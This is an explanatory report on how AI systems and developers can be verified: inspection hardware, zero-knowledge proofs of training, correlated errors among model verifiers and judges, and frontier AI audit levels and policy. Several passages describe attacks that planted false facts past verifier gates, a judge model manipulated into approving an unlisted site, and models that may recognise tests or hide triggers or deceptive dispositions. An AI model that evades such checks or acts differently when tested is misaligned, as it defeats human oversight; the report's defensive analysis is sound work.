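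Under the same formula, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a forbidden request if one request in a million is forbidden. Random checks could therefore detect a secret training run that occupies a noticeable share of a data centre, but they would probably miss a few requests for help with a weapon. The formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

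Cankaya's paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system. The system needs guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that all traffic passes through the taps. Radio signals or power lines could carry information around the taps, and Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Leaks that small may be acceptable around the AI servers, where the worry is that the inspected state will run secret work. In the auditing room, where the inspecting state's computers handle the inspected state's secrets, leaking even a few bits could matter.

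### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another proposal would build the gate into the hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are secure devices attached to AI chips that check the chips' work against agreed rules. In early versions, a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the whole server, and the server blocks work that breaks the rules. A simpler design with a similar effect slows a chip down unless its licence is regularly renewed.

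Such hardware could prevent violations, whereas a network tap would only help to detect them. It would also give whoever controls the rules the power to switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. Like attestation, the enclosure is vulnerable to an owner who can tamper with it in private.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

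In Cankaya's auditing room, the inspecting state's computers handle the inspected state's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for this, because the inspected state would do the calculation itself and hand over only a proof. Cankaya treats them as a second plan for when the technology matures, and estimates that 100 chips using an existing method could prove about 11,000 responses a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the inspecting state could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the day's responses broke the rules.

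Training is harder to prove because it involves far more calculation. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang claim in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that the proofs could cost 2 to 10 per cent as much as training. The proofs would replace developers' own reports of how they trained a model. They would not need specially made chips, which the three researchers expect to take six to ten years to develop.

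The developer first publishes a fingerprint that covers the training procedure, the data and the model's initial weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while a network tap records fingerprints of the traffic between servers. An auditor later picks steps and values at random. The developer reruns those steps and produces a proof that the values match the earlier fingerprints and follow from one another by the declared arithmetic. The auditor can check the proof on a laptop in milliseconds without seeing the data, the weights or the model's design.

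The developer can also commit to a limit on total computation, and each proof then includes a running total. This would help enforce laws such as the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but relies on them to report the figure.

Most of the saving comes from sampling. Proving a single training step of a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, even with only a sample of the arithmetic checked. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps is to prove ten in full and make 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000. If 1 per cent of the steps were false and the auditor sampled 1,000, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.004 per cent. But if only one of the 100,000 steps were false, the chance of missing it would be 99 per cent.

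The overhead figure is partly an extrapolation. To make reruns possible, the chips have to give exactly the same result every time, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent while training a much smaller model on eight chips, and estimated the rest of the overhead. In some of the ways developers split a large model across chips, existing methods for getting identical results reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes new software to avoid this.

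The word "possible" in the title is also a little strong. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. According to the paper, a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that send each piece of text to only some of their parts, both common at the frontier. The estimate of 36 months to a deployable prototype depends on progress on 13 open problems.

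### Proving that nothing is hidden

Zero-knowledge proofs of training still require physical trust. Without the network tap, every fingerprint would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a training run that never took place. Somebody has to install the tap, guard it and make sure no other cable leaves the building.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the developer declared. The developer could prove that it trained a modest model while training a larger one in a building nobody has inspected. It could also finish the declared run, copy the weights to that building and continue training there. Cankaya's taps have the same limit, since they record traffic only in data centres where the inspecting state has installed them.

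Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden data centres by tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a register lists two million chips and a state has diverted 5,000 of them, or 0.25 per cent, to a secret site. Inspectors who ask to see about 1,200 chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the diverted chips. This works only if the state cannot present a substitute and the register is complete. Chips that a state smuggled in or made in secret would never enter the sample, and owners already hold millions of chips that nobody has tracked from the start.

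Other evidence can help reveal hidden data centres. Satellite images may show cooling equipment and power lines, and suppliers and construction workers may talk. Building underground or spreading training over many small sites would make detection harder, but would also cost money and involve more people who might talk. Hardware that stops working without a renewed licence would make a hidden data centre useless, provided the licence system covered all the chips and nobody had broken it.

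Verification can only show that a hidden project above a certain size is unlikely. This gives less assurance as algorithms improve, because a smaller cluster can then produce the same model. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power or capability will hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

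### Nuclear warheads and AI models

Nuclear inspectors can detect a signal that a weapon's owner cannot switch off, an advantage AI inspectors lack. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, which pass through a missile's casing. Under New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear was not a warhead.

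Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead is more delicate because a detailed measurement would reveal its design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a comparison that avoids this. The inspector has a reference warhead, perhaps one taken at random from a deployed missile. The owner passes a beam of neutrons through the reference warhead and the object being checked, to an array of detectors on the far side. The number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that would bring them all to the same total for a genuine warhead.

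Suppose a genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one point and 450 at another. The owner preloads the first detector with 700 and the second with 550, so both end at about 1,000. A genuine warhead gives the same total everywhere, and the inspector learns only that it matches the reference. A fake that blocks a different number of neutrons gives uneven totals. The owner cannot adjust the preloading to suit a fake, because the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. The proposed detectors are tubes of droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Like Cankaya's glass splitters, they contain no electronics that either side would have to trust.

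AI inspectors could similarly check that the model a developer is running is identical to one that passed its tests, by comparing fingerprints inside a sealed auditing room or with a zero-knowledge proof. But the usefulness of the comparison depends on how much inspectors know about the reference. They have good reason to believe that a warhead from a deployed missile is real, but they know much less about what a tested model will do in situations the tests did not cover.

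Detectors cannot pick up a model's dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive its users or to help with an attack when given a secret phrase. Power use and network traffic reflect how much calculation the chips do, but two models of the same size can do the same amount of calculation and behave quite differently because their weights differ. Inspectors therefore have to test for dispositions through the model's behaviour. They cannot try every input, and the model may recognise the test.

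This is a strong objection to any claim that physical measurements can show a model to be safe. Cankaya lists detecting hidden triggers as an unsolved problem, and Baker and colleagues leave open whether the available tests measure the right risks. The objection has less force against rules about activity. Compliance with an agreement not to train models above a certain size, or not to deploy any model outside an approved list, depends on how much computation was done and which model ran. Inspectors can check both without knowing anything about the model's dispositions.

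### More assurance and more exposure

A state may refuse even a feasible measurement because of what else it would reveal. *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, begins with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have provided some assurance but also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

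The essay argues that the same conflict will be worse for AI. A missile silo is separate from ordinary industry, but a single data centre may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. An inspector who measures enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading developer organises its work. A long series of even brief reports might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspecting state can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

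Limiting this exposure leaves more uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further inspections. A War on the Rocks essay proposes, as a design requirement, that the inspected state be able to verify what a check collected, kept and disclosed, but it treats as unproven whether anyone could meet this requirement against a hostile state.

Stronger assurance need not mean more exposure, because a check can be designed to disclose only the property that both sides have agreed on, as in the warhead comparison and the designs by Cankaya and by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. If the auditing room reruns 3,000 records instead of 300, the inspecting state still learns only whether they passed. This argument seems right in principle for a single answer about a declared data centre, but nobody has yet tested it on a frontier system against a capable opponent.

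The reply is weaker when there are many answers over time. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state send results in batches or at random times, which hides some of the pattern. The inspecting state's device could also leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so Cankaya wants the two states to agree on how many failures they will tolerate. Zero-knowledge proofs of training still reveal the number of steps and layers and the approximate size of the model to the auditor.

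The promise of minimal disclosure is hardest to keep when a check fails. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors, any of which could look like tampering. To tell a fault from tampering, the inspecting state will ask for more information than the original check disclosed. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on the stages of such an investigation, but leaves the details open.

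None of this cryptography can check an owner's claim that a building contains no AI chips, because it only proves things about declared work, and none is declared there. The inspecting state can send people in, but they will also see whatever else is in the building. Otherwise, it has to judge from chip registers, satellite images and informants how likely the owner's claim is to be true.

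## When several checks count as independent

Suppose the company adds a second check on who owns the new bank account and pays only if both checks accept. In a trial with forged invoices, the first check wrongly accepts 2 in 100 and the second 5 in 100. The pair is much safer than the first check alone only if the second check rejects most of the forgeries that the first accepts.

### The corroboration bound

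Zhang and colleagues, who designed the gate that collects certificates, give a bound for this case. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance that all of them wrongly certify the same fact is at most the product of their false-acceptance rates:

ε(joint) ≤ ε(1) × ε(2) × … × ε(*m*)

If the company's two checks are independent, a forgery passes both with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one time in a thousand. At the other extreme, every forgery that passes the first check also passes the second, so the joint rate is still 0.02 and the second check adds nothing. If each forged invoice is for €8,000, the first check alone leaves an average loss of €160 per forgery, and an independent second check cuts this to €8.

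Most real pairs fall between these extremes. The joint rate is always 0.02 multiplied by the second check's error rate on the forgeries that the first one missed. The second check's overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate that error rate. A correlation of only 0.1 between the two checks' errors would raise the joint rate from 0.001 to about 0.004.

The paper assumes that every pair of verifiers is independent, which is enough to justify multiplying the error rates of two verifiers but not of three. Three checks that each err half the time can be independent in every pair and still all err together a quarter of the time, while multiplying their error rates would give an eighth.

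Zhang and colleagues also tested their system without corroboration, by having the gate consult only one verifier. In that test, 40 per cent of the attacks that planted a false fact got through, compared with none when the gate consulted all three of the programs that read the page. The appendix cited for the 40 per cent figure does not break it down by verifier, so the figure may depend heavily on which one the researchers kept.

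They then attacked two verifiers at once. All 300 joint attacks failed against verifiers they had already hardened, and all 100 succeeded against two verifiers without the fixes. The paper presents both results as matching the product bound. However, each verifier's own error rate was either 0 or 1, and at those rates the product equals the joint error rate expected if the errors were fully dependent. The tests are good evidence that each verifier must be hard to fool by itself, but they cannot show whether the errors are independent.

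An attacker can also make independent checks fail together. The bank's name check and a phone call to the supplier would rarely both fail by accident, but a fraudster who opens an account in a very similar name and diverts the supplier's calls defeats both.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the teams' errors would be independent. This method, called N-version programming, runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Reliability estimates for such systems assumed that the versions failed independently.

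Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs passed 200 entry tests, the researchers ran them on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

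Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many tests as would be expected if their failures were independent. This happened even between programs written at different universities. One program from Irvine failed on all 323 tests that one from Virginia failed, although their separate failure rates implied less than one shared failure.

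About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson had used a specification already debugged in an earlier experiment and did not think it had caused the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

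The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures.

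*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 combinations of model and agent software received the same specification and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
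| Random tests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | About 126 | About 115 |

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the possible trios, 68 per cent never failed. The gain would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently, because the expected 115 coincidences would have left the average trio with about 0.3 failures.

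Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent had received. Even two very different checkers at the company could make the same errors if they work from the same unclear payment policy.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 per cent; random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 per cent; random choice would give about 13 per cent.

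Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A company that uses two of the best models to check each other may therefore get less independence than from two less accurate ones.

Comparing shared errors with random choice overstates how much models' errors depend on each other, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. To adjust for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models each question five times across ten benchmarks and used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each mistake was. Models still shared more errors than expected by chance, although questions that are hard for every model probably account for some of the excess.

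The two researchers also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They took each model's answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much two answers had in common by compressing them. If C(*x*) is the compressed length of answer *x*, and C(*xy*) that of both answers joined together, the distance is

(C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) / max(C(*x*), C(*y*))

Two answers that compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together are at a distance of 0.5. Tieman and Markou removed the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error then fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers were barely related to shared error, with figures of 0.141 and 0.139. Picking models that are far apart on the compression measure might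 therefore halve the shared error above chance, but nobody has yet tested whether a panel chosen this way makes better decisions.

Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. By comparison, 15 independent voters who were each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions.

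In a fourth measurement, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This result needs more caution than the other three, partly because the human range comes from earlier work on other questions. Forecasters also share some error whenever a surprising event occurs, because anyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is then wrong in the same direction.

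### One model checking another

A model often checks another model's answer by working out its own and comparing the two. If both have made the same mistake, the wrong answer passes. On the 71-model set that Kim and colleagues used, this would happen almost twice as often as it would if wrong answers were random. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models got scores that were too high, especially those from the same company as the grader. Better models got scores that were too low, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

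These are exam questions, and checking a payment is a different task. On tasks closer to payments, the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested approved most of the unsafe actions, while the approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested refused nearly all attacks once a trusted display showed them the action's real effect.

Better evidence therefore seems to matter more than a second opinion. A second model, even one from another company, would add little if it had only the same forged invoice, but it might add a good deal if it also had the bank's record of who owns the account.

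### Exact questions for software, judgement for models

One proposal that follows is to give questions with exact answers to ordinary software, and leave to a model only those that need judgement. For the invoice, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Has the company already paid this invoice number? | Software, from the payment records |
| Is the account number the one on file? | Software, by comparing the two |
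| Does the description of the goods fit the order? | A model, with a person for doubtful cases |
| Does the new account belong to the supplier? | The payee's bank, and a call to the supplier's old number |

Software gives the same answer whenever it is given the same records, and when it makes an error, an engineer can find and change the rule that failed. Using software also narrows the question left for the model and reduces the chance that someone could manipulate the model's answer.

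For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 tasks to exploit a judge's reasoning. In six of them, the user's instruction named a plausible billing website that was not on the approved list. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed four of these six actions because they followed the instruction. The gate checked only whether the site was on the list, so it blocked all six.

Fixed rules reject only what their writers anticipated. A forged invoice with a new number, correct arithmetic and a description copied from a real order would pass most of them. The software should therefore be able to return "unresolved", which the gate would treat like any other missing evidence. Software also repeats its mistakes exactly, so an altered supplier file would cause the same error every time.

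### Who checks the verifier

A verifier can be wrong, so another verifier has to check it, and that one needs checking too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that this regress has no end. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it, and the chain usually stops at a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Having a verifier check itself does not solve the problem, because a bug could make it report that it is correct. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what a formal system can prove about itself. Yampolskiy applies the argument to software and AI as well as mathematics.

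This rules out certainty, but a company doesn't need certainty to decide whether to pay an invoice. Yampolskiy accepts that further checking makes a result more likely to be correct, which is enough to justify a control that reduces losses.

Adding checks can soon stop helping, however, if they share a weakness. Suppose every check wrongly accepts 2 per cent of forgeries, and a quarter of those errors come from a flaw they all share. Two checks would then let through about 0.52 per cent of forgeries. A hundred checks would still let through 0.5 per cent, because the forgeries that exploit the shared flaw pass all of them.

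Engineers have two main ways to lower the risk. One is to make the final verifier small and open, so that people who distrust each other can all inspect it. Yampolskiy cites estimates of between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. At those rates, a 500-line checker would contain between one and 25 bugs, and a million-line system between 2,300 and 50,000. Several people can also read 500 lines closely, and each can write a rival version to compare. These are good reasons to have a small program check a proof that a large AI system has found. But small programs can still have faults. The students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had between 327 and 1,004 lines and averaged more than one fault each after passing 200 tests.

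The other way to make checks independent is to combine mechanisms that fail for different reasons. A proof checker may have a bug, a bank's register may contain a clerk's mistake, and a cloned voice may answer a phone call, but no single accident is likely to cause all three. Cankaya's auditing room uses different owners for the same purpose, by requiring rival states' computers to agree before any result leaves. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if both states ran the same faulty software.

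Somebody still has to establish that the mechanisms fail separately. The company could test this by putting 1,000 forged invoices through both checks. It would expect one to pass both if the errors were independent, and about 20 if they were fully dependent. The company could easily tell these two extremes apart, at least for forgeries like the ones it used.

Butler and Finelli, who wrote about flight software at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that it is not feasible to test for independence by experiment when software must almost never fail. If two independent checks each erred once in 10,000 cases, they would err together once in 100 million, and confirming that would take hundreds of millions of realistic tests. The alternative is to argue from how the checks work that they have nothing in common, but Butler and Finelli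 consider such arguments too weak to justify assuming independence.

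## Checking what AI developers claim before a model is trained or deployed

The company that lets an agent pay its bills rents the agent's model from a frontier developer. The developer decided the model was safe enough to sell long before the altered invoice arrived. The company saw little of the evidence for that decision, and a mistake in the decision would affect every customer at once.

### The facts behind a release

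A decision to release a model relies on the developer's account of how it tested the model. An outsider would want to check five facts in that account:

| Fact | How it can mislead | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | The tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous skill | Run private tests that the developer has not seen |
| Which model it tested | Customers get a different version | Compare statistical signatures of the two versions |
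| The result | The developer reports only its most favourable runs | Repeat a sample of the developer's own tests |
| Which safeguards were on | A filter hid what the model can do | Test the model with and without its safeguards |
| Whether those safeguards run in the live service | Someone relaxed a filter after the test | Monitor the live settings and read the release records |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to check developers' claims before a model is trained or deployed. Most of these checks need the developer's cooperation, because public documents seldom show exactly which version the developer tested.

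Before training there is no model to test, so a verifier checks the developer's plans: how much computing power the run will use, how the developer will protect the finished weights, and what result would make it stop. Several laws and bills use the amount of computation to decide which models need scrutiny, because a developer knows it in advance. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this measure as a first screen but not as a definition of risk. A developer can stay just under the threshold, or add capabilities after the main training run with little further computation.

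A check just before release may also come too late. Developers use some models internally first, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer gets, and may never release them.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to information that the developer does not publish. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and also evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a developer could truthfully report a weak safety programme.

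The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that come from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would also cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines only one part can reach a conclusion that is correct about that part but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who examines only the public service might find excellent safeguards and miss that the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

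Many of the paper's more than forty contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from a demand for audits. Their proposal would still place many constraints on auditors, including limits on their finances and oversight by an outside body that could withdraw their accreditation.

### Four levels of assurance

How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

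| Level | Time needed | Access needed | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Anything the company hides, and systems outside the audit | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, plus test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
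| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or interview any relevant employee | Tampered hardware or monitoring equipment, and collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus inspections at short notice and physical tests of hardware | Methods of cheating that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

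At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the two higher levels are meant to catch deception, and an AAL-4 audit would have to satisfy a rival state.

An auditor could draw much stronger conclusions at AAL-3 than at AAL-1. After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, though a better search might have found some. An AAL-3 auditor could report that records of computing use rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

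Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They describe the costs as loose estimates. They also rely on expert expectations for what each level can detect, so nobody can yet say what share of false claims an AAL-2 audit would accept.

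An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when one of these changes materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the live service continuously. There is no agreement on how large a change must be before a certificate lapses.

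A company may also refuse to show the auditor some evidence. If it has no good reason, the auditor should infer that the evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

### Gaps in present assessments

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, no existing assessment regime met their definition of frontier AI auditing. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Their contracts were usually confidential and negotiated one by one, and some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. Evaluators focused on models and much less on safeguards or how companies made decisions. Their findings also applied only to a single point in time, because developers often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

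Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at AAL-1. These checks were voluntary and involved only a few developers.

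### Verification Coverage

An audit of a developer does not settle whether a particular customer should use the model for a particular job, because a model's abilities can differ sharply between similar tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants worked faster and better with AI on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. They therefore want institutions to authorise each use separately, and propose a measure called Verification Coverage to support the decision.

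The measure has six components. Each scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. Take a bank that wants a model to decide on small loans and has done most of its preparation well:

| Component | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does the real use fall within the authorised use? | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, and well enough? | 1 |
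| Monitoring maturity | Would the bank detect failures after launch? | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1 |
| Contestability | Can a rejected applicant get reasons and appeal? | 0 |
| Revocation readiness | Has the bank set out when and how it would withdraw the model? | 1 |

The overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) = 0

Because of the zero, the bank cannot receive authorisation until it creates an appeal process and has the deployment evaluated again. If all six scores were 1, the bank could be considered for authorisation, but the responsible institution could still refuse.

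An average would give the bank a high score of 5/6, or 0.83. Konrad and colleagues reject averages because strength in one component doesn't make up for the absence of another. The bank can learn from excellent monitoring how many applicants the model wrongly rejects, but those applicants still have no way to appeal. An average also hides which component is missing, since a bank with an appeal process but no plan for withdrawing the model would get 0.83 too. They allow a weighted average as a supplement if the six separate scores always appear with it.

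The rule would be demanding in practice. One review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9 per cent included a prospective study of performance after sale. A strict scorer might give many of the others a zero for monitoring.

Konrad and colleagues say that this is not a validated score. Nobody has shown that deployments with six ones cause less harm than deployments with five. The scoring also involves hidden judgement, because somebody has to decide what share of queries must fall within the authorised use to earn a 1. If the bank fills in its own scores, the profile is another claim for someone to verify. But even a self-scored profile would require the bank to state that applicants cannot appeal, which a general report on the model's accuracy would leave out.

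### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As National Law Review describes it, the companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems.
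2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both groups of checkers.

The Accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding, but it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. According to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense later.

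The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed after a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. They don't specify what the auditor may examine, and the word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own.

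### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

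Letting evaluators read internal discussions could remove the main weakness of AAL-1, where auditors see only what the company selects. An evaluator may find, for example, that staff doubted a test the company later reported as a success. This access would still fall short of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues say requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that sees the unredacted reports, and payment from a source other than the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it chose the evaluators itself and made the commitment voluntarily.

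OpenAI says it is expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that better access alone will not make their tests good predictors of how a model behaves in the world.

### Government review and state law

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for a voluntary process in which developers give the US government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency designs the process, and the order doesn't require the group to disclose how it assesses models. According to De Mooy, the White House intends to keep the framework secret, and the administration reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its model assessments.

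De Mooy argues for openness but accepts that some secrecy is reasonable. Under export-control rules, the government has long published the technical thresholds that companies must observe while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI, and could also publish how many models it reviewed and the outcomes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an audit, so a developer could comply even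 if it reported that no outside evaluators were involved.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Who chooses the outside checker? | What must the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Left open, but the companies are to hire auditors | Nothing |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, a company commitment | Anthropic | METR will publish its results |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, developers take part voluntarily | The government does the checking | Nothing |
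| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer, if it uses one | The framework and the summaries, with redactions for trade secrets and security |

Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verification organisations. Developers can choose to seek certification, which would help them in court but not protect them from all liability. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea.

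### When the developer pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. Auditors know that a favourable report is likely to win them the next contract, so the developer doesn't have to ask for one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. It also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it overlooked signs of fraud. They cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives shifted findings in management's favour.

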